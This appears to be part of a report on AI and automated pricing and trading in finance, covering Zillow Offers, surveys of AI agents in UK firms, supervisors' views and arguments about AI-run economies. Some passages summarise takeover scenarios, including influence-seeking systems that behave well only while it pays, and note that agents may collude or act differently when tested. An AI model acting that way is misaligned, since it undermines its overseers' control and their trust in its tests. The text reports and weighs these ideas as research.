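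An estimate can influence prices and still be useful. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* reports on a study of Pittsburgh, which found that the Zestimate benefited the housing market overall and reduced inequality between neighbourhoods. The study, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, notes that estimates tend to be less accurate in poor neighbourhoods. Sellers there have less information from other sources, so even a rough estimate may help them.

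### Why Zillow Offers failed

In 2018 Zillow began buying houses through a business called Zillow Offers. It made quick cash offers, did some repairs and tried to resell within a few months. From February 2021 the Zestimate served as the initial offer for many homes. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of that year and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. In October it stopped making new offers, blaming a shortage of repair workers. On 2 November it closed the business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each one it owned.

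Zillow's own purchases could have contributed through a feedback loop, by pushing up local prices and then its valuations, but Zillow bought only about 0.6% of the homes sold in the United States that quarter. Its share was higher in a few cities, so some local effect is possible. However, if automated purchases had inflated local prices, Zillow's larger rival Opendoor should have had similar trouble, because it bought over 15,000 homes that quarter, often in the same cities. Opendoor reported no write-down on that scale.

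Forecasts that were slow to adjust fit the timing better. Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for several months later. House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, and Zillow's homes sold for more than it had forecast. When growth slowed in the summer, its offers still assumed large increases. If Zillow expected a $400,000 house to gain 6% before resale and it gained 2%, the error would be $16,000, enough to eliminate a thin profit. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company was closing the business because prices were difficult to forecast.

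Adverse selection would have made these errors more expensive. It occurs when the people who accept an offer are those for whom it is too generous. Suppose Zillow values identical $300,000 houses correctly on average, but half of its offers are $15,000 too low and half are $15,000 too high. If owners accept only the high offers, it overpays by $15,000 on every house it buys. If an outdated forecast also raises all offers by 3%, it overpays by about $24,000. Owners also know about noisy neighbours and damp basements that a model can miss.

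Adverse selection helps to explain the surge in purchases, since more owners accepted Zillow's offers when they became more generous than other buyers'. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had also deliberately raised offers to catch up with Opendoor, which would have attracted more sellers with overvalued homes. Adverse selection alone doesn't explain why earlier purchases sold so well, because owners could reject low offers then too.

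Forecasts that responded too slowly are therefore the best explanation for when the losses began, and adverse selection probably made them larger. The feedback loop has the least support. This is consistent with Opendoor's loss of $928 million in a single quarter of 2022, as mortgage rates rose and house prices weakened. Data on the offers that owners rejected would show how much adverse selection contributed, but Zillow has not published them.

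### Proxy failure and higher profits

Zillow Offers was partly a case of proxy failure. Zillow based its offers on its own valuations and so selected the houses it had overvalued, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Its forecasts were also slow to reflect changes in the market, but this was an ordinary error because the market would have changed without Zillow. The Zestimate is a milder case of proxy failure when it influences the sales that Zillow uses to check it.

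The German petrol stations show a system-wide effect without proxy failure. The data on rivals' prices remained accurate, and the software helped stations earn more once their competitors used it too. Rent software is probably a similar case, but if shared recommendations distorted its estimates of how tenants respond, it would also involve proxy failure, and landlords would profit from the error.

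Zillow had good reason to stop relying on a bad forecast, and it closed its home-buying business within weeks of halting new offers. Landlords and petrol stations have no similar reason to give up software that raises their margins, so any correction has to come from new competitors, courts or regulators.

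## Surveys of AI use in finance and supervisors' assessments

Unlike pricing software, AI trading agents have left few records, so surveys are the main evidence on how many firms use agents and how much those firms let the agents do.

### AI agents in British firms

The main source for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others responded, and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions about AI agents.

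| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms using such agents |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The last row represents about two firms. The most common agents help with office work and coding. At most 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or starting payments, or planned to in the coming year.

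These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. Firms that use agents may also have been more willing to complete the long questionnaire. If none of the other 91 firms used agents, the 80% would fall to 43%. The survey also misses agents that belong to private customers and to foreign funds outside British regulation. The American broker Robinhood alone reported roughly 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents in September.

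A survey of AI agents also gives little information about older automated rules, such as portfolio insurance, the 2010 sell program and the crypto exchanges' liquidation software, which all worked without a language model. The low figure for broad autonomy is therefore reassuring only about AI agents, not about automated selling in general.

Estimates of how common autonomous agents are in finance depend heavily on how autonomy is defined. CIO Dive reports a June survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The two surveys roughly agree if "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, but differ by a factor of almost 30 if it means broad autonomy. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of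 adoption with some scepticism because there is no clear definition.

### Private investors

Private investors mostly use AI for advice. In a Fidelity survey described in International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*, 23% of British investors used tools such as ChatGPT to help make investment decisions. The figure was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55. Older investors usually have more money, so AI probably influences less than 23% of the money invested.

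An estimated 382,000 British adults without a financial adviser used AI to help with decisions about £47.4 billion, or about £124,000 each, according to an analysis reported in Professional Adviser's *AI becomes one of UK's leading 'advisers' with £47.4bn under influence* (2026). But Ingham (2026), in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*, reports that few people would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade their investments.

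### How few companies supply the systems

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the British survey, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35%. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of reported relationships with such companies. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

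The supply of AI models was less concentrated than that of cloud services, at least in 2024. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* puts the top three suppliers' shares in that year's survey at 73% for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data.

Cloud concentration is a reasonable indicator of how many firms an outage could stop at once, but a poor indicator of correlated trading, because two banks can run different trading rules in the same data centre. Even concentration among model suppliers is a weak guide to correlated trading, because models from different companies can react alike, as Ross and colleagues found.

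Supplier concentration can be a poor guide to how many funds will sell at once. Suppose four funds of equal size buy their models from one supplier, but sell after losses of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. In a second market, four funds of equal size use four different suppliers, but all sell after a loss of 10%. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. For the suppliers, it is 1 in the first market and 0.25 in the second. Yet a 10% loss makes only two funds sell in the first market and all four in the second.

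Setting a target for the index could make it even less useful, through the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The funds could meet the target by buying the same underlying model through different resellers, which would lower the index without changing their trades.

Concentration does affect trading when the shared model itself makes errors, as in Kohli's test of false information. A supervisor could measure correlated trading directly by giving the same scenarios to many firms' systems and comparing the orders they produce.

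### The Bank of England's position in 2026

In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that firms had not adopted advanced AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk". It expected the risk to grow, potentially rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden set out this judgement in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejects that description and lists the Bank's surveys, industry groups and plans to simulate trading agents.

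The committee had a stronger case on suppliers. Since the end of 2024 British authorities have had detailed rules for overseeing "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any. The committee wanted it to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

Breeden (2026) sounded more urgent by June, in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could increase volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. But her most immediate concern was cyberattacks, which firms in the October survey also ranked as the most serious system-wide risk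 of AI.

Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's learning programs provide some support for the warning about collusion, but they traded in a simulated market.

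The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended.

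Deposits are an example of system-wide failure without proxy failure. Suppose a tenth of a bank's £10 billion of deposits belongs to customers whose agents look for the best interest rate every day. If a rival raises its rate, £1 billion could leave within a day, although every agent has served its owner well. The bank might then have to sell assets quickly to pay those customers.

The Bank's view of how widely firms use agents therefore changed little between April and November, but its concern about controlling them grew. The most concrete present danger in the November report is that hedge funds with a lot of debt follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. This danger doesn't depend on AI agents. The Bank's market contacts suggest that some of these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields by cutting their positions. The effect on British bonds was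 limited.

### Supervisors elsewhere

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has concentrated on how each firm manages its AI. In October it called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Its 12 recommended practices cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management, but many firms could follow all of them and still sell at the same time.

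In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggested that exchanges review their trading halts and margin rules, and that regulators require more information from hedge funds and similar investors. Some of its evidence came from AI-run exchange-traded funds, which replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. Several of the AI funds traded even more in the turmoil of March 2020. This is weak evidence of correlated selling, because frequent trading doesn't show that the funds sold the same shares at the same time.

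In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, gave more weight to similar models, speed and dependence on a few suppliers. They suggested changes to trading halts and to capital and liquidity rules. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also warns about heavy reliance on a few suppliers, but as a threat to firms' operations.

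All these bodies consider the danger plausible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than independent assessments would be, because they rely on much the same research and the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, chairs the FSB.

### Kill switches

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. She raised this as an idea to explore and cited no evidence that they would work.

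Individual firms already have something similar. Since 2018, British and EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This guards against failures like the one at the American broker Knight Capital in August 2012, when a faulty program traded shares for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the error. The firm lost over $460 million.

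A market-wide off switch for AI agents is harder to justify because it would also stop agents that are buying. Suppose investors are trying to sell $100 million of shares a minute and buy $80 million, and agents account for $50 million of the selling and $45 million of the buying. Switching off the agents leaves $50 million of sell orders and $35 million of buy orders. The excess of sell orders falls from $20 million to $15 million, but there is now $1.43 of selling for each dollar of buying, up from $1.25, so the price could fall faster.

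The best support for a switch that freezes AI agents' orders comes from Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which a ten-minute freeze nearly prevented the headline crash. But the simulation was close to the ideal case for a switch, because the agents were the sellers and other investors were ready to buy. In a real market, traders who expected the switch might sell early, as some have before trading halts. Officials would also need to know which orders came from the faulty model, and Business Quarter reports that firms still need ways to determine which system started a transaction and on whose authority.

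### Stress tests and other safeguards

The Treasury Committee recommended stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks. In her April letter, Breeden agreed that such tests are valuable. She said the Bank would include AI scenarios in its broader testing, but she did not commit to a separate exercise.

There is good evidence that testing many firms together can reveal problems that separate tests miss. In a British exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then revised their plans as they learned how others would act. Some funds were relying on loans that their banks did not intend to make. Supervisors could run AI agents through such a test directly and repeatedly, without having to trust a firm's description of its plans. The main weakness, which Breeden acknowledges, is that some AI models behave differently when tested.

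Requiring a person's approval, as the FSB proposes, would slow some sales, and slower selling reduced losses in Kohli's simulations. But the requirement could also slow buyers. In the 2022 gilt crisis, pension trustees often took too long to supply cash. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action, so the effect would depend heavily on when firms require approval. If they all required it at the same level of volatility, many agents would stop to wait for approval at once.

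Breeden also suggests building public policy goals into agents' objectives. No experiment supports this yet, and the proposal would need a measurable indicator of market stability, which agents could learn to improve without making the market safer. Hall proposed more familiar controls in a 2024 speech, including tests in simulated markets with many agents and tightly monitored stop-loss limits. Stop-losses protect a single firm, but they greatly deepened the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

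Designating suppliers as critical third parties would address outages, such as the one caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, but would do little about correlated selling. The safeguards in Breeden's speech do not include varying risk rules between clients, the single remedy that worked best in Kohli's simulations.

### How far off autonomous trading may be

Citing the Financial Times, 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. This supports traders who think autonomous trading is a long way off. These firms have the money and staff to adopt it early if they trusted it, so their caution is fairly strong evidence that it is not yet ready. Strict rules now could also discourage useful applications, since AI hedge funds' returns have so far been less correlated than those of other funds.

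The firms' caution is weaker evidence of what they will do in the next few years, because a company can change its policy much faster than regulators can write rules. In the October survey, another 14% of firms planned to introduce agents of some kind within a year.

People who make the final decision can also pass on a shared error. Suppose five traders at different firms use the same model, and each independently follows its recommendations 85% of the time, about as often as property managers reportedly accept recommended rents. If the model's recommendation to sell is wrong, the chance that at least four of them sell is about 84%. None of these firms would count as using an autonomous agent. The 80% of firms that use agents to support decisions may therefore matter more for correlated trading than the 2% with broad autonomy, depending on how often their staff reject an agent's recommendation.

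## Arguments about an economy run largely by automated optimisers

Few financial firms yet let AI agents act with little human involvement, but some researchers have tried to work out what would happen if such systems made most of the decisions in an economy. Nobody has observed such an economy, so their conclusions depend on how profit, output and similar indicators would behave under much stronger optimisation pressure than today's.

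### Profit under stronger pressure

The best-known argument comes from an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning works by trying many actions and keeping those that score well. It therefore helps more with goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit, than with goals they can't, such as making customers' lives better.
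2. Companies and governments will give automated systems measurable goals as proxies for what they want.
3. When powerful systems pursue these proxies, the proxies come apart from their purpose. Companies eventually make money mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
4. People will correct the proxies for a while, but the economy will become too complex for them to do this unaided. They will hand the corrections to systems that also pursue something measurable.
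5. People therefore gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

Suppose a company could make product improvements worth $10 million, $5 million, $2.5 million and so on in yearly profit, while each trick that misleads customers is worth $3 million. Managers with time for two changes would choose the two best improvements, but software that can make twenty changes would make those two and then add eighteen tricks. Profit and human welfare therefore diverge from the third change onward. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because profit was a good guide to human welfare only while the company could do little to raise it.

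The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In the discussion below the essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo this kind of manipulation. Christiano himself wrote there that in the median case he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have long studied people who hire others to act for them, and have not found that smarter agents serve their employers worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who still gain only modestly at the employer's expense. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off with less capable advisers. His argument is a good reason not to assume that capability alone makes agents harmful. But Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden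 actions and easy coordination between agents, and automated systems could worsen both.

Christiano also describes a faster failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while good behaviour gains them more influence. A war or cyberattack could then start a chain of breakdowns, as each failing system pushes others into conditions that were absent from their training.

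### Firms that sell to one another

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about output instead of profit. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms managed by software work faster and more cheaply, so firms that keep human managers fall behind.
2. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from outside.
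3. Competition favours the firms that expand production fastest, whatever their owners or customers would prefer.
4. Governments can't keep track of the firms, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.
5. Production therefore keeps growing after it has stopped serving people, and eventually uses up the farmland, water and air they need.

While the firms still need human customers, more output means more and cheaper goods for people. Output stops tracking human welfare once the firms can do all their buying and selling with each other. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and with banks automating to keep up. The ending is the same because the pressure to produce doesn't depend on who takes each step. He therefore wants to reduce that pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

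The story's third premise needs more support. A firm could automate everything, trade with other automated firms and still pay its human shareholders. Competition would squeeze people out only if serving them took a large share of a firm's earnings. Suppose two equal firms earn 10% a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other pays out a twentieth of its earnings. After 50 years, the second firm would still have 44% of their combined capital. If it paid out half its earnings, it would have only 9%.

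A firm that keeps people in charge has to pay them, and it may also lose business because they decide more slowly than software. If its board has to approve each large deal, for example, it could lose the deal to a rival whose software decides in seconds. Owners might then give up control of decisions long before they lost their dividends, and have trouble regaining control if the dividends stopped.

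### When wages no longer pay for most spending

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Its first premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. The second is that AI will do most of this work better, so competition will push employers and governments to replace people. The third is that losses of influence reinforce each other. For example, companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future and might even die out.

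In the economic part of the argument, the indicator of human welfare is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Growth stops being a good indicator of welfare when people no longer receive income through wages and nothing replaces it.

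Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and people spend $70 billion of it. Automation triples output to $300 billion, but wages shrink, and people can spend $90 billion from all sources. They are richer, but their spending directs 30% of the economy instead of 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Now suppose people used to spend half of their $70 billion on housing, food and energy, and automated firms' demand for land and power triples those prices. The same housing, food and energy would cost $105 billion, which is more than people have. This is absolute disempowerment. GDP growth would look strong in both cases.

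The arithmetic is sound if AI replaces nearly all work, but earlier technologies mostly made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. People could also live on shares and state benefits. Kulveit and colleagues accept this for the milder case, so the dispute is about whether governments would keep paying people whose work they no longer need. Either outcome seems possible, judging by countries that live on oil revenue. Norway has remained a democracy, while several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits but give them little political power.

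*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If falling wages caused a depression or a revolt, investment in AI might collapse long before the final stage.

### Barriers between agents and people

Part of the danger might be avoidable if trouble among AI agents couldn't spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents by whether they were planned and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect that, without deliberate action, a large, unplanned and highly permeable market will emerge, in which a crash among agents could harm everyone else.

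One barrier Tomašev and colleagues consider is a separate currency for agents. Suppose agents hold tokens worth $10 billion, and a rule lets them exchange at most $100 million a day for dollars. If a panic starts, only 1% of the tokens' original value can leave on the first day, which gives officials time to respond. But anyone who needs dollars from their agent that day may have to wait. They say a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. No single company can choose how permeable the market is, because that depends on where everyone else trades.

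Using a separate currency as a barrier against crashes could make Critch's problem worse. In the main version of his story, the automated firms switch to their own digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they need to audit those firms. A separate currency would therefore be safer if regulators could inspect every transaction.

Markus Brunnermeier, who co-wrote the model of margin spirals described earlier, also favours some separation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), his paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, introduces the idea of asymmetric understanding. In ordinary asymmetric information, a seller knows that a car has a bad engine and the buyer doesn't, but both know what a bad engine is. Under asymmetric understanding, an AI agent can learn how people think and respond, but people can't translate the agent's decision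 rule into human concepts. Prices then become harder to interpret, and central banks are at a disadvantage because agents may predict the banks' behaviour better than the banks can predict theirs.

Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets so that people can fall back on a part that works without AI, and giving central banks simpler, blunter rules that rely less on markets. Suppose a central bank buys bonds whenever their yield rises by a full percentage point in a week. Agents that have learned this rule could sell just enough to turn a rise of 0.9 points into 1 point, then sell the rest of their bonds to the central bank. Buying on a fixed calendar would prevent this, but the central bank might then buy when nobody needed help. Brunnermeier also thinks deliberate vagueness would stop working, and that only genuinely random decisions would remain unpredictable.

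A human market is not very useful as a fallback unless traders keep using it. If the AI market offers better prices on ordinary days, most traders will leave the human market, which may then have few buyers in a crisis. Brunnermeier calls his proposals speculative and thinks AI's advantages in finance probably outweigh the risks. He also accepts that explainability is a matter of degree, so a central bank with good AI tools of its own might reduce its disadvantage.

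### Growth figures as a target for officials

Economic output is already a target in some countries. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017) reports that officials fabricated data under a policy that closely linked promotion to economic growth, and that city mayors benefited most directly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimate in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* that China's growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official figure, based on local indicators that are harder to manipulate. China's national statistics bureau adjusts the figures that local governments send it. According to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, these corrections were roughly accurate until 2008 and then increasingly fell short. This resembles Christiano's claim that people can repair a proxy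 only for a while, although the bureau's problem didn't involve AI.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with countries' brightness at night, which satellites record and governments can't easily fake. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that they overstate growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The gap remained after he adjusted for many differences that could change how much light goes with each unit of output, such as the mix of industries. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks, which makes manipulation the most likely explanation.

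Democratic governments may also overstate economic growth. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues find that overstating growth by about 1% precedes a rise of about 0.5% in support for the party in power. Some of the apparent overstatement could be real growth that voters notice but satellite data don't capture.

These studies are good evidence that people distort a figure when their careers depend on it. They don't show that an economy can produce more and more while its people become worse off. The officials exaggerated output, whereas in Critch's story the output is real and the statistics could be accurate. Satellite data exposed the exaggeration, but it would be less useful if governments promoted mayors based on how bright their streets were.

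### More code but few more releases

Software development is a better test of what happens when automation greatly increases a measurable activity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately.

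| Measure | Increase with all generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

A manager who judged productivity by code changes would overestimate the gain in releases sixfold. The number of new apps rose moderately across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace.

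Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code and review counted equally in a standard production formula with that elasticity, doubling the code without more review would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

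The study doesn't prove the larger claim either. Nothing in it shows that developers or AI tools were trying to maximise code changes, so the gap looks more like a bottleneck than a proxy failure. It also has little data on quality and omits software that companies write for their own use. If anything, it shows that human work still limits what automation can produce, whereas Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe an economy where it no longer does. But the bottleneck also gives companies a strong reason to automate code review.

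### What could correct a bad indicator

Competition can correct a company that profits by misleading people, because a rival can win its customers by treating them better. This works only if customers can tell the difference, and buyers of AAA mortgage securities couldn't until the defaults began. Competition also fails when rivals gain from the same conduct, as German petrol stations did in two-station markets once both stations had pricing software. And it can't solve Critch's problem, in which competition itself pushes people out.

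Consumer choice makes companies produce what people will pay for. This influence depends on people's share of total spending, so it would weaken if wages collapsed, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. It could fail sooner if the systems that sell products also control what buyers learn about them. AI assistants that work for buyers might help, provided their makers don't take commissions from sellers.

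The strongest reply to Critch and to Kulveit and colleagues is that law can use taxes and shareholders' rights to keep income flowing to people even if nobody needs their work, and can address harms that buyers never notice. But law is slow. The American renters' case over rent-setting software took about four years to settle. American competition law is also mainly concerned with harm to consumers, such as high prices, so it might miss firms that sell cheaply while escaping human control. Law would fail if companies became rich enough to write it, or if countries relaxed their rules to compete for business. International agreements could limit that competition, but only if governments could check that others were complying.

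Governments can also replace an indicator that has stopped working, as Britain did with its money-supply target. To do this, they need another way to observe the outcome and someone with a reason to report it honestly. Suppose a regulator uses software to reduce misleading sales and judges it by the number of complaints. The software could lower that number by making complaints harder to file. Independent staff who interviewed a random sample of customers would discover the problem, as long as the customers knew they had been misled.
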